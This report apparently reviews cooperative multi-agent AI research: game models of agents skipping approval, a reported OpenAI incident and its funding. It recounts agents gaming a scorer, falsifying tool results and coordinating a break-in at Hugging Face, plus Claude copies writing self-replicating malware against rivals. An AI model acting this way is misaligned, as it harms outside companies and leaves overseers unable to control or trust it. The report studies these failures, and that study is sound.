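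Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent that can launch its campaign, ask the marketing manager or scrap it. Both agents aim to make the firm money, but each expects that if only one campaign runs, its own would gain 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the firm's profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with agent 1's estimate first.

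| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to ask. Both are therefore corrigible by the single-agent test. But suppose both plan to ask. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from asking and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 now expects a loss of 0.10, but going back to asking would increase the loss to 0.18. Both campaigns run without the manager's approval, and both agents expect a worse result than if they had both asked.

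Agent 1 refuses to ask because the manager might mistakenly cancel campaign 1 and leave the firm with only campaign 2, which agent 1 thinks is bad. The formula gives the same answer. When campaign 2 is running anyway, launching campaign 1 adds 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1 expects this gain to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for asking falls from 0.5 to 0.16. The limit falls because the agent's uncertainty about the gain has shrunk much more than the expected gain, which is only a little smaller.

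The problem disappears if the campaigns' profits add up, because each agent's contribution is then the same whatever the other does. Agents that would ask permission when acting alone also ask in a group of any size. Agrawal and colleagues proved this, but they also found failures with several other ways of combining profits and consider the additive case a fragile exception.

In an earlier draft, Agrawal and colleagues used the example of two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. A system should wait if it expects the other to wait (6 instead of 4), but act if it expects the other to act (3 instead of 2). Here the systems might be fine if each could trust the other to wait, and research on communication and commitment could help with that kind of problem.

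These are small models with strong assumptions. The agents choose simultaneously and can't talk or learn from each other. Agrawal and colleagues also count it as a failure if an agent shuts itself down without asking, which may be wasteful but is rarely dangerous. The advertising agents can override the manager's switch. A developer that built a switch its agents couldn't override would avoid the worst of the problem, whatever the agents believed.

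### A powerful system that nobody built

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They argue that safety research has mostly imagined AGI as one system that one laboratory trains and tests. General ability might instead appear first in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. No single developer would have built this network, so none would have tested it as a whole. One agent might be good at finding data, another at analysing it, a third at writing software and a fourth at choosing which of the others to hire.

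One proposal is to let agents trade in controlled markets wholly or partly separate from the real economy. Rules would govern transactions, agents would build reputations, and people could inspect the records and intervene. Much of this resembles the institutions described in the 2020 agenda.

The argument is plausible but still a hypothesis about how AGI might arrive. It seems less pressing now that a single leading model can search, analyse data and write software, since there are fewer skills for a network to pool. But large numbers of similar agents can still share discoveries and divide up work, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

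### The message board at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

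Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software from the same internal service, where they could also leave each other notes. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the note-leaving to training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call linked it to ExploitGym but said the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

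*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Two METR employees and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on a shared message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them reasoned. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched eventually used the board. Most were probably looking for a way round a task they couldn't do. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any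 model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without hacking anything. They didn't submit them because they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, but OpenAI had not set one up, and the agents could have got full marks immediately by submitting the flags.

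The agents became fairly well organised. One with a much larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's work and sent hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it. Agents announced a "hold" or a "veto" to stop others from interfering with shared files, and began signing messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might teach the others something. One agent replied "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to do this when others urged it to, while it still had most of its budget left.

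On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the internet. The next morning, another discovery gave the agents access to data inside the company's systems, and hundreds of them dropped other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents suddenly stopped running, including the attack's main coordinators, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents also broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July.

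### Why the agents joined

OpenAI emphasises that the agents wanted to find solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every motive the agents expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
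| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or dividing up work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The system labelled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels closely. It also did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that Sol had misled it. But in both accounts the agents meant to cheat, and only the intended method differs.

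The agents also knew they were doing something wrong. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One called it malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Agents falsified tool results in at least 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small tests of the method. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter their records said they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

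It is harder to say how much the agents influenced each other. They certainly shared tools, gave orders and pressured reluctant ones. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. This may reflect conformity, but the agents ran on the same two models and many had the same kind of impossible task, so each could have decided separately to join after learning of a way into Hugging Face. Participation did climb steeply just after one agent showed that the way in worked.

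Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, goes further, inferring that the group made its members' failings worse and that bad behaviour spread from agent to agent. Anderson cites one agent that justified continuing because of "peers doing it". OpenAI also lists messages between agents as a cause, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. But Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to persuade. Rerunning the experiment with and without a board would test Anderson's inference, but METR couldn't do that because OpenAI had locked away the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

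Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help. Anderson accepts that this group is at best mixed evidence for that. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company, but their goal was still to pass a test.

### Training agents to work for other agents

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. An orchestrator agent can divide up a job, start a few subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. If a subagent earns reward when the whole job succeeds, it presumably benefits from accepting other agents' requests and gains little from checking whether the sender has the authority to give orders. An agent trained this way might treat a note on an unofficial message board as an assignment.

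OpenAI's training records provide decent evidence for part of this story. OpenAI searched them and found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate even when the official tool was off, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. It believes the habit came from team training. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had also increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent copied a hidden reference answer and earned a reward for it.

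There is much less evidence on deference. Anderson writes that OpenAI believes subagent training was important in making agents defer to one another. OpenAI's technical report links team training only to the use of improvised channels. A researcher suggested to METR that such training could explain why agents followed requests from the board, but investigating this was outside METR's agreed scope. An experiment comparing models with and without subagent training would be more convincing than these remarks.

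Anthropic's models have done something similar on a smaller scale. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson guesses that Anthropic probably trains subagents much as OpenAI does. Anderson would be more worried if agents coordinate simply because they have learned that it helps with hard tasks. A developer can change how it trains subagents, but it is unlikely to stop rewarding agents for finishing hard tasks.

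### Agents that sabotage each other

Making agents less willing to follow one another could cause the opposite problem. In a 2026 experiment that Anderson describes, Anthropic had several copies of Claude convert the same code, some into one programming language and others into another. Human programmers would probably have asked their manager which language to use, but the agents often tried to stop their rivals or shut them down, and some escalated to "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

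In some ways this is a clearer example of group failure than the message board, because each agent had a harmless instruction that it could have carried out alone. But an agent that will write malware to finish a translation was already unsafe, and testing it alone didn't show this because it had no rival to attack.

Developers therefore face a trade-off. An agent that defers to other agents is easier to draw into collusion, but one trained to resist them may keep pursuing its own goal and be harder to correct. Claude formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena after it was trained to resist other agents.

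It is also unclear how much more capable a group is than its members. Anthropic found that coordinated agents discovered about as many software flaws as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson replies that real attacks benefit more from coordination, since a group can do more before the defenders react. METR believes OpenAI's agents reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have reached, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information. But it acknowledges that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

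### A predicted risk and a badly designed test

Supporters of multi-agent safety research can fairly say that they predicted this. The 2025 report warned that groups might develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual", and it listed swarm attacks and collusion against safety schemes. But the prediction was broad, since the report names 33 kinds of problem under its ten headings and almost any accident with several agents would match at least one.

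OpenAI's decisions explain at least as much. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, launched tens of thousands at once, let some run for days and connected them all to the same service. Its training had rewarded similar cheating, and its staff had missed the significance of several warnings. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software that surround its public coding product cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure to less than 1% of the usual level. If those figures are right, OpenAI could have prevented the attack without a theory of how groups behave.

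These explanations are compatible. A single agent can cheat on an impossible test, and OpenAI's agents were doing so before they found each other. The group turned that cheating into an organised attack by about 700 agents. The incident is therefore good evidence that flawed agents can do more damage together, but it does little to show that safe agents become dangerous in a group. The advertising example comes closer to showing this, though it is hypothetical.

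Most of OpenAI's planned changes would make sense even for a single agent: stronger isolation, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and less reward for cheating. A few are specific to groups. OpenAI plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels, and to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate an incident.

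## Whether research on cooperation makes AI safer or only more capable

OpenAI wants its agents to be warier of messages from strangers, but it also trains them to work in teams. Research on how agents interact could serve either aim. The claim that this research mainly serves developers' products would be easier to believe if cooperation simply improved as models became more capable, or if the skills that help agents cooperate helped them cheat and threaten just as much.

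### How each skill can do harm

Suppose Celine's agent works out that Rowan would pay up to $70 for the bicycle. It can then avoid asking for $80 and losing a sale that suits both people. It can also ask for $69 and still make the sale, and it may be able to tell which lie about a rival buyer Rowan's agent would believe.

The other three skills in the 2020 agenda have harmful uses too. An agent must learn what makes a message convincing to get others to believe its honest messages, and a liar needs the same knowledge. An agent that can commit to being candid can also commit to posting a damaging review unless its demands are met. Institutions help whoever belongs to them, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the dark web's reputation systems help criminals cooperate.

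Researchers can't simply leave out the harmful capabilities, because cooperation often depends on coercion. People keep contracts partly because a court can punish them if they don't. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that competition between groups is a good way to teach agents to cooperate, and agents that learn this way would probably learn to fight as well.

Some versions of a skill may still be safer than others. A contract needs both parties' consent, so neither has to accept one that leaves it worse off, whereas one party can make a threat alone. The agenda therefore suggests that joint commitments may favour cooperation more than one-sided ones. It suggests something similar about messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, since an agent that keeps losing by listening to them can stop. But the ability to refuse a contract or ignore a message protects only the parties involved.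 A price-fixing contract between two shops is also a joint commitment, and it harms their customers.

### Why better cooperation might help anyway

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large gains in cooperative skill tend to benefit society if they are widespread. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, whereas harm to outsiders is a side effect that may not happen. That is true, but the harm can be larger than the benefit. In the simulated market where two pricing programs learned to collude, for every 100 potential customers, the sellers together gained about $20, while the customers who still bought paid about $26 more in total.

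Dafoe and colleagues also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, just as chess players who all train harder keep roughly the same rankings. This requires everyone to improve together, but Anthropic's employees with the weaker model lost money to colleagues with the stronger one. The argument also works better for haggling than for destructive threats. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence can cancel those threats too, citing nuclear weapons, which they say have not so far made the world more destructive. But one historical case is weak evidence that AI agents would deter each other as reliably.

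Their last argument is that large cooperative groups seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones, since single cells gave way to colonies and societies, and tribes to states. However, a large cooperative group can succeed without benefiting everyone, as empires have.

### Can anyone measure differential progress?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) responds to these dangers with a principle it calls differential progress. It wants to fund research that advances skills that raise social welfare in many settings more than it advances skills that are just as useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others.

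The principle is sensible, but CAIF's description includes no way to measure it. A direct test would be to train one of two copies of a model with a new technique, then compare the copies on joint welfare and deception. Someone would still have to decide how much extra deception to accept for a given gain in welfare. The answer would also depend on who gets the technique, since a skill that is harmless when everyone has it may be dangerous when only one company does.

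The nearest thing to a working measure is the test that Ren and colleagues devised for safety benchmarks. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on a common scale, they looked for the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched:

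ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. This formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 between a safety benchmark and capability as low. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A high correlation suggests that the benchmark mostly tracks capability, so a company could train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

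Their results on ethics show why it is better to measure a benchmark's correlation with capability than to guess it. More capable models tended to score higher on a benchmark of moral knowledge (a correlation of 0.82), but lower on benchmarks of whether models avoid harm and power-seeking in text adventures (−0.50) and whether they avoid flattering the user (−0.67).

The test has limits. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random scores would also have a low correlation. The correlation also depends on developers' choices, since a company may give its most capable model the most safety training. Even if a problem shrinks as models improve, it may not shrink fast enough.

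The test can show whether capable models tend to cooperate more. Its most important limit for the usefulness claim is that it can't show whether teaching a model to cooperate makes it more capable, or whether anybody would pay for the result.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

Early evidence suggested that language models cooperate less when they reason more. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a game in which four players each decide whether to pay into a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally, so each point paid in earns the group two points but returns only half a point to the payer. OpenAI's GPT-4o paid in 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% when the researchers made it reason through 15 steps first.

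They also compared ordinary models with versions built to reason before answering. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95 | 16 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 100 | 96 |

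Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, but hardly at all in Claude, and DeepSeek's model barely cooperated to begin with. A player who defects in a single prisoner's dilemma earns more, so reasoning may simply have made the models better at the game. That explanation is less convincing for the repeated pot game, where groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932 points after ten rounds, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on their contributions.

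Later work suggests that reasoning is less decisive. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models cooperated at more similar rates and that their cooperation depended more on what the other player was doing. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games, mostly over several rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, its generation or whether it could reason.

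Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. If capability drove cooperation, both developers' models should have changed in the same direction. Scores for coordination, where the players' interests mostly agree, differed little across the 25 models.

Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with 40% for its cheaper ones. But Affonso tested the larger models only against scripted opponents, such as one that copies the other player's last move, while the cheaper ones also played each other, so part of the gap may come from the difference in opponents. Each larger model also played each opponent only once per game.

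A model's average cooperation rate can obscure why it cooperates. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth of ten rounds but never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A customer who saw only the first nine rounds might think the two agents were equally trustworthy.

### When helping costs nothing

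Selfishness can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a shared workplace for 20 rounds. Each copy needed information that others held, and lost nothing by asking for it or sharing its own. The researchers instructed every copy to maximise the group's revenue.

A simple program that always asked for information, shared it and submitted finished work completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and use it. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15%.

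Yadav and colleagues conclude that several models withheld information. The evidence is strong for o3 but odd for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version yet fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests. Perhaps o3-mini could not handle so many requests at once.

They also ran a version of the safetywashing test on their eight models and found a correlation of 0.16 between capability and performance, which is low by Ren and colleagues' standard. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with almost any relationship. The measure of capability was also doubtful, because it ranked models by which answers people prefer, and Ren and colleagues classed that ranking as an alignment benchmark.

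Together, these studies are decent evidence that cooperation will not improve by itself as models get more capable, which counts against one version of the usefulness claim. But the workplace experiment shows why a low correlation between capability and cooperation can't settle whether the research makes AI safer or only more capable, because a company that runs ten agents on one job would pay to stop them withholding files from each other.

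### Changing the rules instead of the model

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked which rules lead selfish models to cooperate. They used the prisoner's dilemma and three other games: a three-player version of the common pot, an investment game in which the second player can keep all the profit, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both end up at the lowest price. They prompted each model to maximise its own points. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash.

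Contracts and mediators can each get both agents to be candid in the bicycle sale. Suppose Rowan and Celine sign a contract under which an agent that bluffs against a candid one must pay it 3. A candid agent then gets 3 whatever the other does, while a bluffer gets 2 against a candid agent and 1 against another bluffer. A mediator can get the same result without payments. It promises to be candid for both agents if both hand it control, and to bluff for an agent that hands over control alone. An agent that hands over control gets 3 if the other does too, and never gets less than it would by bluffing.

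The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with the partner's record and its past partners' records | 23% | not tested |
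| New partners, with the partner's record only | 32% | not tested |
| Same partner each round | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these rules except the simpler reputation scheme can support full cooperation among players who make no mistakes at any stage, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue. The differences between the rules in practice are therefore informative. Reputation did badly, although it is the usual remedy in markets full of strangers, and it did worse when the models were given more background information.

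The effect of competition between models depended on the rules. Without any rules to support cooperation, the fairly cooperative GPT-4o died out and everyone ended up worse off. With a mediator or contracts, the models that spread were those that cooperated when it benefited them. This is encouraging for safety because it doesn't depend on every developer training its models to be kind. But models also need some ability to use these rules. With a mediator, GPT-4o got 24% of the possible gain, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models got between 76% and 87%. Such a benchmark may therefore track capability more closely than one that counts kind choices.

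Cobben and colleagues tested five kinds of intervention on six models in written dilemmas and had less success with contracts. Contracts raised the share of socially best choices by only 3 percentage points, compared with 31 for mediators. Their contracts were descriptions of a binding agreement added to the story, whereas in *CoopEval* the models drafted contracts, voted on them and then faced real changes in their payoffs.

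Some interventions backfired. In games of chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the models could exchange messages, and to 38% with contracts. When a model learned that the other would swerve, it often drove straight on. A developer that tested its agents only on teamwork would probably miss this.

### A contest with unfamiliar partners

Both benchmarks use short games with fixed choices. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest closer to ordinary life. The agents talked and acted in plain English, with a language model as game master. The five scenarios were choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state, organising workers and taking part in a reality show.

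Entrants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory and planning method, but did not supply the model itself, so nobody could win by using a more capable one. This controls for capability more directly than a correlation does. The organisers tested the agents in situations the entrants had not seen. In some, most of the players were copies of the entrant's agent and a few were outsiders. In others, the agent was a newcomer among players with their own habits. Finally, the five best agents played each other.

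Some agents did moderately well at negotiating, but they struggled when success depended on persuading others or enforcing a norm. Smith and colleagues scored agents by how many players cooperated, and designed each situation so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. That design keeps the scoring clear, but it leaves out situations in which cooperation is harmful. An agent that learned to persuade stubborn strangers in this contest could also use that skill to sell people things they don't need.

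### Why another prisoner's dilemma may not help

How often a model cooperates can change completely from one test to another. The table compares four models' cooperation rates in Affonso's repeated games and in the prisoner's dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues wrote as stories.

| Model | Repeated games (Affonso) | Single stories (Cobben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
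| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

The Gemini models look like much better partners in the first test than in the second. Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, which may explain the Gemini scores, but the scores of GPT-5 Mini and Nano changed in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of the stories but consistently defected in *CoopEval* when no special rules applied, where it was arguably just following the instruction to maximise its own points.

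Wording accounts for some of this. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models chose the self-interested action about 91% of the time. The number of past rounds a model can see can matter too. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemmas when it could see one past round and in 25% when it could see 80, while models from Google and Meta cooperated almost every time in both cases.

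Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation anticipated much of this in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, arguing that toy games are too simple to predict behaviour in real settings, that language models' behaviour depends too much on framing, and that the famous games were probably in their training data. Models may also cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing goals, which could give false reassurance, and they may behave better when they recognise a test.

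The criticism of framing has held up best. The point about weak goals has become less convincing since November 2025, because Gemini 3 Pro's switch in the final round looks strategic, and so did the attack on Hugging Face. Recognising a test may be less of a problem in some benchmarks, since Cobben and colleagues found signs of it in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

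Tilli proposes that researchers study the properties of agents instead, and lists 27 in five categories. They include whether an agent keeps commitments at a cost to itself, whether it dislikes others doing well, how well it predicts others, and how easily others can exploit it. Some studies would establish how a property affects groups of agents, and others would measure how much of it a particular agent has. For example, researchers have found that agents share resources more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everyone did the same. A developer could then check whether its own agent reasons that way.

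Tilli's approach could make differential progress measurable. It distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, so a study could report whether a training method made a model more trustworthy, more skilled at deception or both. A model might still be trustworthy when a task is framed one way and not another, though using many different tasks to test each property should help. No property is good in every setting, since even trustworthiness can help a cartel. Tilli accepts this and would keep simulated games as a check on predictions.

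### When research on conflict adds anything

Better measurements would not show that the research is needed. Future AI systems capable enough to start a serious conflict might also be capable enough to see that both sides would do better with a deal, and to find one. Research aimed specifically at conflict can matter only if such systems sometimes fail to reach one.

Research on cooperation could fail to make AI safer because an agent, especially a large neural network, may find it easier to start a fight than to prove that its intentions are peaceful. Developers in a race might also deploy agents before the tools for proving this are ready. And an agent that wants its rival to suffer may not see the conflict as a loss, in which case better promises and more information won't stop it.

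The research must also add something to ordinary alignment. If every agent did what its principal would want after careful thought, few would start pointless wars. But an aligned agent could make a binding demand long before anyone understood the consequences, and its principal might be unable to cancel it. It could also misread its principal's wishes during a crisis, when no one can correct it. If alignment failed altogether, an agent without spite would probably still do less damage than one with it, and researchers might be able to influence whether an agent is spiteful early in training.

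By this standard, the most valuable topics are how to stop agents from locking in bad bargaining policies and how spite arises in training. Counting how often today's models cooperate helps mainly as preparation for that work. Training a company's own agents to share information looks much less valuable, because they have the same principal and may have no conflict of interest to resolve.

### What developers would pay for anyway

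When CAIF considers a research area, it asks whether the work is "likely to be done anyway". For several parts of the field, it probably is. Customers want agents that predict what the other side will do, bargain well and resist scams, and companies want teams of agents that share what they know. Yadav and colleagues found that spelling out the best procedure roughly doubled the output of models that were bad at the task, and that a small bonus for sharing helped models that withheld information. Any business that runs many agents could use both findings immediately. OpenAI already trains agents for teamwork, and Anthropic has trained Claude in business skills.

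Contracts and mediators are a harder case. A marketplace owner has a reason to provide them, since more successful deals mean more business, and Tewolde and colleagues offer their benchmark to both developers and market designers. But a mediator between rival companies' agents also benefits the rivals' customers. Each company would prefer someone else to pay for it, so the market will probably provide less of this research than would be useful.

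Developers have the least reason to pay for research whose benefits go to people outside the deal. One property on Tilli's list is whether an agent will punish those who break a norm, even when it was not the victim. In Li and Shirado's experiments, when a player had treated someone else badly, GPT-4o paid to punish that player 98% of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59% of the time. Such punishment could make a market more honest, but Rowan would be unlikely to choose an agent that spent Rowan's money punishing a seller who had cheated a stranger.

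Customers are also unlikely to ask for research on how spite arises or on bargaining policies that nobody can later undo, though a developer might fund it out of concern about a catastrophe or a lawsuit. The usefulness claim therefore mostly holds for research that makes an individual agent a better negotiator or teammate, but mostly fails for research on outsiders and rare disasters.

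## Who pays for cooperative AI research and who governs it

Research on outsiders and rare disasters has few paying customers, so it depends on donors. One Swiss nonprofit, which made its early money from a cryptocurrency and then invested in Anthropic, has provided almost all the funding for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). The funding claim, that developers or people with a stake in them provide the field's money and hold its governing posts, is more accurate about CAIF's board than about its funding.

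### Where the first $15 million came from

The public first heard of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) on 4 May 2021, through a commentary in the journal *Nature*. The Center for Emerging Risk Research had pledged CAIF $15 million. On CAIF's website, the center described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with "the quality of life of future generations". The center started in 2019 and changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later to Macroscopic Ventures. It had around $200 million in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good).

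Much of that wealth seems to have come from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the details. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the Swiss nonprofit, became FTX's chief of staff in 2019, when the exchange was letting early employees buy its new token, FTT, for 5 cents each. Donnelly asked to take $562,000 of his salary in tokens, about 11.2 million of them, and had FTX send them to the nonprofit as a grant. Public trading opened within weeks at $1 per token, making them worth $11.2 million on paper.

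The nonprofit made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. Today in the Markets cited anonymous sources who said that most of the nonprofit's wealth originally came from the tokens. If so, their price must have risen a lot or the nonprofit must have invested the proceeds well, since $11.2 million would not have covered even the pledge to CAIF. Donnelly's lawyer replied that the tokens were unpaid wages and did not belong to the exchange. Coinlive reported that about $30 million of the nonprofit's own assets were stuck on FTX.

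In 2019 the donor's fortune depended on the price of a crypto token, so influence from AI developers isn't a reason to dislike the money, though there are other reasons.

The donor that funded CAIF also pledged $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021 to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under Vincent Conitzer, who co-wrote several of the papers on safe Pareto improvements and on programs that simulate each other. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the donor has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, which did much of the other work on bargaining failures. This part of the field, which has the least to do with developers' products, therefore relies heavily on one donor's continued funding.

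### A charity with one donor

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists an income of £1.97 million, of which Polaris supplied £1.95 million. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists donations of £2.36 million, about the value in pounds of that year's $3.0 million payment from Macroscopic. One donor thus provided roughly 99% of the charity's income in both years.

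Events and small items brought in about another £30,000 over the two years, and even if developers had paid all of it, that would have been less than 1% of the total. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, part of the English regulator's public register, shows no government grants from 2022 to 2024, so governments don't seem to have contributed either. Google DeepMind appears in the 2023 accounts, but as a partner, along with MIT, in running CAIF's contest for learning agents.

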